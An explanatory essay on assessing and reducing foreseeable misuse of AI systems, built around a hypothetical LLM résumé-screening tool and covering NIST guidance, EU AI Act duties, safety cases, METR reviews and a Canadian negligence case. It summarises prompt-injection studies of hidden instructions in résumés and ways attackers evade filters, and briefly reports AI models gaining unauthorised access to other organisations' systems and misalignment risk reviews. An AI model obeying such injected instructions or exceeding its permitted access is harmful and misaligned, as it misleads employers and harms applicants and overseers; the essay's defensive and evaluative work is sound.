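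In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked the institute to distinguish predictable risks, as in drug development, from risks that depend on context, as with chatbots. It also asked the institute to address misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. The four-factor formula does not account for such spread either, because it adds up separate uses as if one misuse could not set off another.

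Other critics focused more on the order of the work. The think tank IAPS responded to the first draft by recommending that the objectives be arranged by stages in a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The second draft kept its seven objectives but added a diagram linking them to those stages. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the greater detail on timing and asked for five further changes, beginning with risk thresholds.

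No public record shows the guidelines going beyond a second draft. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page updated that month, gives March 15, 2025, as the closing date for the second round of comments. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's online policy tracker, lists no step after NIST began processing those comments the same day.

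NIST has since turned to narrower questions of measurement. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft about tests that run without human participants. On November 24, 2026, NIST released a draft on measuring uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 22.

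AI 800-1 suggests comparing past predictions with what actually happened, which would suit almost any developer. Before release, the hiring tool's developer could record that it expects 12% of employers to reject applicants without reading their applications and 1% of applicants to hide instructions in theirs. A year later, it could use its logs to measure how far off its estimate for employers was, but for applicants it could count only the kinds of hidden instructions it had learned to recognise.

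## Reducing the risk and deciding on release

The developer of the hypothetical hiring tool now has two estimates to act on. Without safeguards, about 3,600 qualified applicants a year lose a chance because employers reject people without reading their applications, and about 800 applications rank too high because applicants hide instructions in them.

Article 9 of the AI Act follows the usual product-safety order for reducing risks: first design, as far as technically feasible, then controls, then information and training.

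The steps are in this order because each relies on more people doing the right thing than the one before. An instruction works only if recruiters at 200 employers read it, remember it and follow it even when they are behind with their work.

The first step can eliminate some problems. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 synthetic résumés. When a model chose between two résumés, their order significantly affected its choice. A developer can avoid this by having the model score each résumé separately. Warning recruiters would achieve little, because they cannot tell which rankings the order has affected.

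### Matching the measure to the misuse

A measure also has to address the cause of the misuse. For example, a training course will not stop an applicant who wants to cheat, and if a recruiter misuses the system because they are tired, a filter will not help.

| Measure | Misuse of the hiring tool that it suits | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a function | Rejecting people in bulk from the ranked list | An employer with 300 applicants who lack a compulsory licence must reject them one at a time |
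| Limit access | Managers using the ranking to choose whom to dismiss | Employers must register each recruiter, and a stand-in may wait days for an account |
| Filter or refuse | Hidden instructions, or applications in untested languages | The filter flags some honest applicants, and the tool won't rank people who write in certain languages |
| Add friction to the interface | Reading only the top of the list | Recruiters spend longer on every vacancy |
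| Have a second person review decisions | Criteria that stand in for age or another protected trait | Employers pay for the reviewer's time, and applicants wait longer for an answer |
| Instruct and train | Honest mistakes about what a score means | Each recruiter loses a few hours |

Recruiters who dislike a safeguard, such as a filter that flags résumés, can complain to the developer, which wants to keep their employer as a customer. Applicants may never learn that the filter flagged their résumés, so the developer has to investigate whether it harms them.

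Terms of use place almost no burden on legitimate users, but they rarely prevent much misuse on their own. The hiring tool's stated purpose ruled out automatic rejection, yet 6 of the 50 pilot employers rejected applicants without reading their applications. Most recruiters have never seen the contract their employer signed, and applicants have no contract with the developer at all. To enforce the terms, the developer has to notice a breach and be willing to cut off a paying customer. Terms are more useful alongside logs that reveal breaches, because the developer can then use the terms as grounds to close an account.

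### How well filters work

Published tests of defences against instructions in résumés give very different results. In tests by Roy and colleagues, models with only the hiring rule in the prompt obeyed about 65% of an unauthorised user's requests to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist someone. Specifying which users could change the rule cut this to 6%. Marking the user's words as well, so that the model could distinguish them from the employer's instructions, cut it to about 1%.

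Three of the four models still followed every request from an authorised user. This matters because a tool that refused all exceptions would also stop an employer from waiving a degree requirement for someone with 20 years' experience.

Similar measures reduced how often models followed instructions inside résumés from about 96% to below 6%, but their effect varied by model. A written warning stopped all such attacks on one model, while another still followed the instructions despite both a warning and marked text. A developer that switches to a newer model therefore has to repeat its tests.

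*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results. Defences written into the prompt reduced attacks by 10.1% and increased false rejections by 12.5%. Training the model to detect foreign instructions reduced attacks by 15.4% and increased false rejections by 10.4%. Since nearly all applicants are honest, such a defence could easily harm more people than it protects.

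Filters also fail when attackers change their wording. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested three filters together on 72 manipulated résumés, and 12 still succeeded. Putting the applicant's text in a separate section, which the model was told to treat only as data, stopped all 72. However, Barach used a simulated model programmed to ignore instructions in that section, so this result was guaranteed. Barach acknowledges that a real model would respect the boundary only partly.

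Barach's detector flagged none of 32 honest résumés, but with so few tests the true rate of false flags could still be about 9%. Even if the hiring tool's filter wrongly flagged only one honest résumé in 200, rejecting every flagged application would turn away 4,950 honest applicants a year to prevent 740 successful manipulations. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person, with the evidence attached. He also warns that false flags probably fall unevenly across applicants, since unusual formatting depends on the software and templates people can get.

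A filter that looks for instructions also misses most applicants who hide manipulative text in their résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examined two collections of real résumés. Among those with such text, 90.5% in one collection and 95.7% in the other contained false qualifications, such as "10 years Python experience", rather than instructions.

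The hiring tool's developer would therefore do better to give the model only the text that a recruiter can see. This would remove both hidden instructions and hidden qualifications, and nobody would need to decide which applicants are cheating. Applicants could still lie in the visible text, but a recruiter can ask about those claims at the interview.

Attackers have several ways around a safeguard. They can reword a request, split it into harmless-looking parts, claim an authority they don't have, or move to another account or product. If they have downloaded the model, they may be able to retrain it to stop refusing.

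A second safeguard helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their failures are independent. If the same wording defeats both, they still miss 10%. A filter combined with a limit on what the model can see is therefore usually better than two filters.

### How well warnings and human review work

Human review is the usual safeguard in hiring. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

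*No Thoughts Just AI* describes an experiment in which 528 people chose whom to interview in 1,526 scenarios. Without recommendations, they picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its picks about 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand reduced the bias in their choices by 13%. The participants were recruited online and had no vacancy to fill, so working recruiters might take more care.

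In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from a model that used both, and were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, the second group followed its model's advice as often as the first group did.

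The warning therefore gave little protection. Professionals working without AI had favoured women, but those advised by the discriminatory model favoured men. Even when either model clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals it advised chose that person only about 55% of the time. But an influence this weak can still change who gets hired if it affects thousands of decisions.

The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This is a difficulty for a law that relies on oversight to address the risks that remain despite its other requirements.

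The most encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency whose recruiters search a CV database for people to contact. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies and compared women's chance of selection with men's as a ratio, where 1 means equal chances.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone, using its top recommendations | 0.699 |
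| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters searching without the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the AI's list and also searched | 0.854 |

The recruiters decided when to check the list, so differences between vacancies may explain part of the gap. But the candidates they contacted were also more balanced as a group than those they had only glanced at. The recruiters could not see names or photographs in the search results, and had to search for some candidates themselves. Participants in the American experiment saw names that suggested race and chose from five applicants. Review probably works better when reviewers find and judge evidence than when they approve a recommendation.

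Reviewers should also read the résumé rather than the model's explanation. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a model's decision, Roy and colleagues found new faults in the stated justification. For example, an explanation might list a qualification that is missing from the résumé, and so support the wrong decision.

Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. The developer of the hiring tool can easily test this by planting some wrongly ranked applications and counting how many the recruiters correct.

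### The hiring tool after its safeguards

The developer changes the tool to hide each score until a recruiter opens the file. Until then, the tool lists applications in order of arrival, because a ranked list would reveal the scores. It also now filters out hidden instructions. The developer then runs a new pilot with 50 employers and repeats the test with 500 résumés. The results of both are also invented.

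| | Before | After | Upper limit after (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that reject people unread | 6 of 50 | 1 of 50 | About 11%, or 21 of the 200 |
| Qualified applicants wrongly lost a year | 3,600 | 600 | About 3,150 |
| Hidden instructions that work | 40 of 500 | 3 of 500 | About 1.75% |
| Applications ranked too high a year | 800 | 60 | About 175 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the fall from 40 to 3. But the result holds only for the wordings the developer tested, and the annual figure still depends on the guess that 1% of applicants try.

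The fall from 6 employers to 1 could be due to chance. If hiding the score made no difference, two pilots of this size would differ by at least this much about 11% of the time (two-sided p ≈ 0.11). The safeguard may well work, but the pilots are too small to show it. If the developer doubled the size of both pilots and got the same percentages, 12 of 100 and 2 of 100, p would fall to about 0.01.

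Running both versions at once, with employers randomly assigned to each, would be better still. Otherwise the second pilot may simply have attracted more careful employers or taken place in a quieter season.

The logs record whether a recruiter opened a file, but not whether anyone read it. A recruiter who wants the scores can open and close 40 files in two minutes, so the developer should count files that were open for only a few seconds as unread.

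This safeguard also removes much of what employers paid for. They can no longer start at the top of a ranked list, so each still has to spend about 500 hours a year reading, and the tool mostly provides a second opinion. Some may switch to a competitor that shows the ranking immediately, which would leave their applicants without the protection. A rule that binds every developer would avoid this problem, but even without one, a developer's losses are a poor reason to leave a serious risk in place.

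### Judging the remaining risk

Whether 600 lost chances a year is acceptable depends on the release criterion, and a developer that chooses the criterion after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one that the tool meets. Suppose the developer had written down before the pilot that it would release the tool only if the upper confidence limit for the share of employers rejecting people without reading their applications was below 5%. Finding one such employer in 50 would fail this test, because the upper limit is about 11%, but finding one in 110 would pass.

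The developer can also compare the tool with existing practice. If 4% of employers rejected people unread before buying the tool, as supposed earlier, the new estimate of 2% is an improvement, although the upper limit of 11% would be much worse. The comparison has to match how people will use the system. At Jobindex, recruiters who used AI alongside their own searches produced fairer results than recruiters without it, but AI alone did worse than either. An employer whose recruiters stop reading applications may lose the benefit that justified using AI. Existing practice may also be unlawful, in which case matching it is no defence.

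A third comparison is with the state of the art, meaning what competent developers can already do. Barach's complete defence took less than half a millisecond per document, so a developer would struggle to justify leaving out something similar. But the term is vague, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, observe that for medical devices "state of the art" seems to mean little more than current good industry practice. They add that in January 2023 Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to compete with OpenAI. If leading companies lower their standards for commercial reasons, a benchmark based on their practice falls too.

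Finally, the developer can weigh the cost of another safeguard against its benefit. Suppose alerts about unread rejections would cost €30,000 a year and save 300 qualified applicants, at a cost of €100 per applicant. Preventing the last 60 successful manipulations would cost €300,000, or €5,000 for each interview saved. If one interview in five leads to a job that is worth €20,000 more to the applicant than the alternative, an interview is worth €4,000. The alerts would therefore cost far less than they gain, while the second measure would cost slightly more than it gains.

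### As far as feasible or as far as reasonable

Whether the developer must pay the €300,000 depends on how far the law requires it to reduce risk, a question that was disputed before the AI Act was adopted. The Commission's 2021 draft required developers to reduce risk "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino trace this phrase to EU medical-device law, which defines it as reducing risk without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk, a definition the AI draft left out.

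In 2010 the Commission objected that the medical-device standard ISO 14971 allowed manufacturers to consider costs. A later edition of the standard stated that in Europe manufacturers must reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when risks had been reduced enough. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs but to record the calculations in a separate document.

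The European Parliament wanted the AI Act to refer to risks "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and to weigh safeguards against a system's benefits. The final text is a compromise that includes Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" but leaves out "reasonably" where it describes the acceptable level. Paragraph 3 limits the whole article to risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, so both sides can find support in the text.

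The argument for a strict feasibility rule, which ignores cost, is that developers pay for safeguards while other people suffer the harm. If developers may consider cost, they have a reason to exaggerate it, and the people affected, such as applicants, aren't there to object. But one more safeguard is nearly always feasible. Every developer eventually stops adding them, and under this rule a developer that stops because of cost has to hide that reason.

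Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a reasonableness test weighted towards safety, such as the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle, which requires a developer to reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The larger the risk, the greater the disproportion a developer must accept. An even-handed comparison of cost and benefit would excuse the hiring tool's developer from paying the €300,000, but this test would probably require the payment, because €5,000 is not grossly more than €4,000.

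This weighted test is the better rule, provided the developer has to show its calculations to someone outside the company. It also avoids the mistake, encouraged by the word "feasible", of assuming that a system is safe enough to release once its developer has done everything technically possible.

### Who should choose the level

Valuing a lost interview at €4,000, as the sum does, is tolerable when an applicant lost it because of a software error, but much harder to defend when the tool ranked a woman lower because she is a woman. She has a right to equal treatment, and savings for employers do not compensate her for being denied it.

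Developers know their systems best, but they profit from a lenient limit on acceptable risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies should set the limit either, because their members come mostly from industry and have little experience of human rights. The draft European standard, prEN 18228, still lets each developer set its own limit. The European Commission wrote in 2000 that judging acceptable risk is "an eminently political responsibility".

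The two authors want regulators to guide these decisions and affected people to take part in them. Parliament's version of Article 9 involved outside experts and stakeholders where relevant, but the final version does not mention them. Involving regulators and affected people is difficult, because a regulator cannot study every product and job applicants have no organisation to speak for them.

Public authorities could instead set a minimum standard for protecting rights and let developers choose a stricter one. American hiring guidelines, for example, use a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. A fixed number is easy to check, but companies may treat it as the target. Jobindex's recruiters, working without AI, would have passed with a ratio of 0.813, even though women were almost a fifth less likely than men to be contacted. Missing the minimum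 should therefore trigger an investigation, but meeting it should not excuse discrimination.

### Release, limited release, delay or abandonment

On these figures the hiring tool isn't ready for full release, since it fails the 5% criterion that its developer set.

A limited release could supply the missing evidence. If 110 employers used the tool for three months, they would process about 137,500 applications. About 80 qualified applicants would lose a chance if employers rejected people unread at a rate of 2%, and about 450 would at a rate of 11%. In a full year at all 200 employers, those figures would be 600 and more than 3,000. Daily alerts could reduce the harm further, because an employer can reopen an application until it fills the job. But supplying even a few customers is still a release under the AI Act, so the developer must either meet Article 9 first or follow the Act's rules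 for testing in real-world conditions.

Delay makes more sense when the harm would be irreversible or when a test without real applicants could settle the question. Recruiters could, for example, work through old vacancies while the developer watches how long they spend on each file. Delay also harms applicants if the tool would have made hiring fairer. The developer should decide in advance which result would end the delay. Otherwise, it may end the delay because of pressure from its sales department.

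A developer should abandon a product when the risk remains too high after every feasible measure, or when the only safeguards that work leave a product nobody wants. It can also abandon just part of the product. The developer might drop ranking in languages it has not tested, or stop showing scores and sell software that only checks for compulsory licences. Abandoning a nearly finished product is hard for the people who built it, so someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch should make the final decision.

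## Keeping the record and watching the system in use

Whoever decides on the hiring tool's release should leave a file that someone unfamiliar with the decision can follow years later, when the people who wrote it may have changed jobs. A regulator, a customer's lawyer or the developer's next safety manager will want to know what the developer knew at the time and why it thought that was enough.

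### What goes into the file

The file should contain:

- the stated purpose, with the version of the tool and of the language model underneath it;
- every misuse the developer considered, including those it set aside, with its reasons;
- the evidence for each estimate, including tests that went badly;
- the measures it chose and the ones it rejected;
- the residual risk, and the criterion for judging it;
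- who made each decision, and when.

The record is more useful if it includes the misuses the team considered and dismissed, along with the reasons. For example, the team might consider that a prankster could flood a vacancy with fake applications, but dismiss this because employers' job portals accept only one application per address. If a portal later drops that limit, the reason no longer holds, but nobody will notice unless the team recorded it.

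The AI Act requires much of this in the technical documentation, which the developer of a high-risk system must prepare before release and keep for ten years. Annex IV lists the contents, including the intended purpose, the design, signed and dated test reports, the human oversight measures, the risk management system, later changes and the monitoring plan. The annex covers misuse only as part of the risk management system, and has no item for rejected misuses or for who accepted the remaining risk. Authorities can ask for the documentation, but applicants cannot. In Canada, federal departments publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments, and Bill C-34 would make chatbot operators publish their safety plans.

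ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how a system's intended and foreseeable uses could affect individuals, groups and societies. For the hiring tool, those affected might include people who stop applying for jobs because they expect software to reject them, an effect the tool's logs would not record.

A developer can arrange this material into a safety case, which Schuett and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is sufficiently safe in a specific setting. They want developers of the most capable models to prepare one before deployment. The hiring tool's safety case might start from the claim that 110 employers can use the tool for three months without unacceptable harm to applicants. That is true only if recruiters read the applications, the ranking works equally well for different groups, hidden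 instructions rarely succeed, and the developer would soon notice if any of this changed. Listing the evidence for each of these claims makes it easy to see that the weakest is the claim that recruiters read the applications, which depends on a pilot with 50 employers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form. Part of it concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims, two of which use the weaker phrase "somewhat unlikely". As with combined filters, several moderately good reasons make a very good one only if they would not all fail together.

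### A complete entry for unread rejections

Here is one entry from the hiring tool's file. The names of posts, dates and figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Misuse | An employer rejects applicants whose applications nobody has read |
| Who raised it | A recruiter, in an interview on February 11, 2026 |
| Likely cause | Managers measure how fast recruiters fill vacancies, and nobody counts unread applications |
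| People harmed | Qualified applicants whom the tool ranks too low |
| Evidence before safeguards | 6 of 50 pilot employers did it; about 3,600 qualified applicants lost a year, assuming a 3% loss rate that nobody has checked |
| Measures chosen | Hide each score until a recruiter opens the file; list applications in order of arrival |
| Measures rejected | A warning alone, because the stated purpose already ruled this out and six employers did it anyway. Removing scores altogether, which remains in reserve |
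| Evidence after safeguards | 1 of 50 employers; about 600 applicants lost a year, upper limit about 3,150. The improvement could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11) |
| Criterion | Upper confidence limit below 5% of employers; set on April 7, 2026, before the second pilot |
| Residual risk | Too high for full release: the upper limit is about 11% |
| Decision | Limited release to 110 employers for three months, with daily alerts about unread rejections |
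| Decided by | Head of safety, September 15, 2026. The head of sales disagreed, and her memo is attached |
| Reopen if | A second employer among the 110 rejects people unread |

The last row follows from the criterion, because a second such employer would push the upper limit above 6%.

The sales department won't like seeing in this entry that the safeguard may do nothing. But if the entry left that out, next year's safety manager would probably take 600 as an established figure.

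### Monitoring after release

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the developer has to decide before release what to monitor. Like the other duties for high-risk systems, this one should start to apply to hiring tools in December 2027.

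Deployers also have to monitor the system and tell the developer about risks, but an employer that rejects applicants without reading their applications is unlikely to report itself. The developer therefore needs signals that don't depend on the employer's honesty. Punzi and colleagues suggest automated alerts for when a measure, such as the gap between groups, passes a set limit. They also suggest watching for unexpected shifts in the rankings and for systematic rejection of applicants from certain linguistic backgrounds. Applicants' complaints are another source, provided the rejection letter lists where to send them.

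Monitoring can also fail without anybody noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. It had not noticed the gap earlier, and it later raised its estimate of the risk from existing types of chemical and biological weapons. The hiring tool's developer could test its alerts each week by staging an unread rejection on a dummy account and checking that the alert arrives.

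### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an online copy of the text, includes the definition. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
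- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters for the hiring tool, because a recruiter always comes between the ranking and the rejection.

The law firm Jones Walker puts the deadlines at two to fifteen days. The ordinary limit is fifteen days, or ten if someone has died. It is two days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests across several member states. A tool that ranked women lower throughout the EU could come under the two-day limit.

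Latham & Watkins, another law firm, explain that the report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. The developer must then investigate and correct the fault. It may not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authority, so it should keep a copy of the faulty version.

In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) treats a system as malfunctioning if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation, for its intended purpose and for reasonably foreseeable misuse. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents* (2025) interprets the draft as covering serious harm caused by such misuse. The fact that recruiters had ignored the instructions would not by itself excuse a developer from reporting the harm. However, the definition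 gives developers a reason to state as little as possible about how their system performs under misuse, because an authority then has less to compare the failure with.

According to A&O Shearman, the Commission treats infringements of fundamental rights as reportable only if they significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale, and discriminatory recruitment AI is one of the examples. Unread rejections would probably not qualify by themselves, because a careless rejection does not necessarily breach anyone's fundamental rights. If the lost applicants were mostly older people or from one region, the developer might well have to report. Like the gap between men and women, that pattern would show up only in results pooled from many employers, so a developer that never collects those results may not learn that it has something to report.

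The draft does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose makers report under Article 55. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

### When to reopen the assessment

Once somebody reports a misuse, it is a known misuse, and the developer can no longer argue about whether it was foreseeable.

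Suppose that in the second month of the limited release, a recruiter writes to the help desk because a browser extension has stopped working. The extension opens every application in the background for a minute so that the scores appear. The developer searches its logs for files opened at exact one-minute intervals and finds them at 11 of the 110 employers. All 11 have been rejecting applicants without reading their applications. At that rate, 20 employers with 100,000 applications a year would be doing the same after a full release. With the assumed loss rate of 3%, 3,000 qualified applicants a year would lose a chance, not many fewer than the 3,600 before the safeguard.

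Blocking the extension would not be enough. The 1-in-50 result came from the same kind of log, so the developer has to check whether recruiters were already using the extension in the second pilot. It also has to correct every other estimate that counts a file left open for a minute as read, and then choose another safeguard, perhaps the one it held in reserve.

Other events should reopen the assessment even if nobody has complained:

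- The model's maker releases a new version, or changes the current one. Punzi and colleagues list model updates, outages and altered output among the possible causes of unfair scores.
- The tool enters a new market, such as another country, or a field like nursing where a licence matters more than a well-written résumé.
- The developer adds a function. Automatic interview invitations, for example, would turn a recommendation into an action.
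- A similar product causes harm elsewhere, or someone publishes a new way to manipulate rankings.
- A safeguard fails, or the reason for setting a misuse aside no longer holds.

The developer rarely has to redo the whole assessment. For example, a new language model affects the tests of hidden instructions and of fairness between groups, but it probably doesn't change how much time recruiters have. If each entry in the record lists its assumptions, somebody can pick out the affected entries in an afternoon. The developer should also set a date for a full review, because a year without any triggers may only mean that the alerts are broken.

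### What outside reviewers find

Few outsiders see a company's full assessment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is an exception and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review concerns misalignment rather than misuse, but the reviewers judged an argument and its evidence, as a reviewer of the hiring tool would. They called their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

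Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

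A correct conclusion reached for the wrong reasons can become wrong without warning. If few employers reject applicants without reading their applications because it is a quiet season, but the developer thinks the reason is that it hid the scores, its estimate will fail in the first busy month. An outsider who checked only the final rating would miss the faulty reasoning.

METR's other reviews in 2026 follow a similar pattern. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating for the risk of sabotage by one of its models but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on AI that automates research, the reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. They faulted it for, among other things, relying on survey answers and missing a route to harm. METR (2026)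 published an update to that review in May and expected Anthropic to revise its public report accordingly.

The reviewers had much better access for the August report's section on the same subject. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take METR's word.

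These reviews all concern one company, which gave the reviewers access. They are good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses in an assessment that looks careful, but they don't show the usual quality of assessments. A typical developer of hiring software may produce much worse ones.

### A checklist for reviewers

| Question | Sign of an assessment done for show |
|---|---|
| When did the developer write each entry? | Every entry dates from the week before launch |
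| Which misuses did it set aside, and why? | None, or none with a reason |
| How many tests support each safeguard? | A success rate without the number of attempts |
| Which results were disappointing? | Every result favours release |
| Would the risk be just as low without the safeguard? | Nobody compared the two |
| Who accepted the residual risk? | "The committee", with no names or objections |
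| What would reopen the assessment? | A promise to "monitor the situation" |
| What has changed since release? | Nothing, after several product updates |
| What has the developer withheld? | Gaps without any description of what is missing |

A reviewer with little time should choose one entry and trace it back to the raw logs. If the entry reads "1 of 50" but 20 of those 50 employers never advertised a vacancy, the reviewer has reason to trust the other entries less too.

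A short file is not a bad sign in itself. A small company with 12 candid entries may have done better work than a large one with 300 pages, and its file is easier to review.

### Does the paperwork make anyone safer?

Critics can object that these duties produce documents without changing products. The paperwork does take time. Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a toolkit for recruitment systems, with 94 checklist items and 488 questions. If each question took two hours, a developer would need 976 hours, or about half a year of one person's work, which could have gone to watching recruiters use the system. Developers under pressure also copy text, as the thousands of identical risk sections on Hugging Face show.

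Even an elaborate safety case can be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors and officials had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that they had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, largely because they already assumed it was safe.

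Preparing evidence for an outsider can reveal things the developer did not know. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

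The incidents did not involve misuse by customers, but the hiring tool's developer could also discover a missed problem while collecting logs for a regulator. This reply is a much stronger argument for requiring logs and test results than for requiring long written answers. Regulators should therefore ask for this evidence first and request only short written answers.

Developers can also be selective with the 488 questions. Punzi and colleagues intend them to satisfy all 94 items, but the questions are prompts, and some will have one-line answers. Ten of the hours saved would be enough to read 100 rejected applications at six minutes each and start checking the assumed 3% loss rate.

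## How foreseeability is judged after harm has happened

Before release, a developer asks what people might do with its system. Judges and jurors ask the same question after an accident, when they already know what somebody did. Courts had often judged foreseeability in hindsight before AI, including in cases where one person's carelessness gave another the chance to do something dangerous.

### A stolen car in Ontario

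The Supreme Court of Canada's *Rankin (Rankin's Garage & Sales) v. J.J.* (2018) arose from a car theft one night in July 2006 in the village of Paisley. Two boys aged 15 and 16, who had been drinking and smoking marijuana, went looking for valuables in unlocked cars. They found a Toyota Camry parked behind a garage, with its keys in the ashtray. The older boy, who had no licence and had never driven on a road, took the car and crashed it on the highway. His friend suffered a catastrophic brain injury and sued the driver, the driver's mother and the garage.

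The jury put 37% of the blame on the garage, 30% on the mother, who had supplied some of the alcohol, 23% on the driver and 10% on the injured boy. The garage appealed to the Supreme Court on the single question of whether it had owed the boy a duty of care. In Canadian negligence law, a duty of care requires a foreseeable kind of harm and a close enough relationship between the parties. A court may still decline to recognise a new duty for policy reasons.

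The garage won by seven votes to two. Justice Karakatsanis wrote for the majority that foreseeability must require more than possibility, because any harm that has happened was possible. She accepted that the owner should have known somebody might steal a car. But the boy was claiming for an injury, so he also had to show that injury was foreseeable, and no evidence connected theft with dangerous driving. Witnesses had described thefts in the area, but none had said that teenagers were responsible.

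She contrasted the garage with businesses that had received a more specific warning. In one earlier case, students stole the keys to six cars from a dealership and came back days later for two of the cars. The dealership knew that young people with no driving experience were the most likely thieves. In another case, a company kept insecticide in an unlocked shed near a shortcut that its employees knew children used. The courts found the harm foreseeable in both cases.

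Justice Brown, dissenting, thought the threshold was low and the boy had met it. Minors are no less likely than other people to steal a car, so he thought it made little sense to hold that the owner should have foreseen theft but not theft by a minor. He also relied on the owner's testimony that he checked every car each evening and kept the keys in a safe. The jury had not believed the testimony, but Brown reasoned that the precautions it described showed what a reasonable person in the owner's position should have foreseen. The majority replied that such precautions showed, at most, that the owner had foreseen theft.

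The dissent is more convincing about the facts, since an unlocked car with its keys inside tempts people who act on impulse, and some of them will drive badly. The majority's rule is still useful because it requires more of a business that has had a specific warning than of one that hasn't.

### From stolen cars to AI systems

Under this rule, an injured person would need evidence connecting the misuse with the kind of harm that followed. Showing only that the developer could foresee "misuse" would not be enough, just as it would not be enough to show only that a garage could foresee theft.

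*Rankin* protects AI developers less than it first appears to, because they usually have far more of this evidence than a village garage, including incident databases, test results and usage logs. If testers have already got a voice-cloning service to imitate a stranger asking for money, its developer can hardly argue that it foresaw imitation but not fraud.

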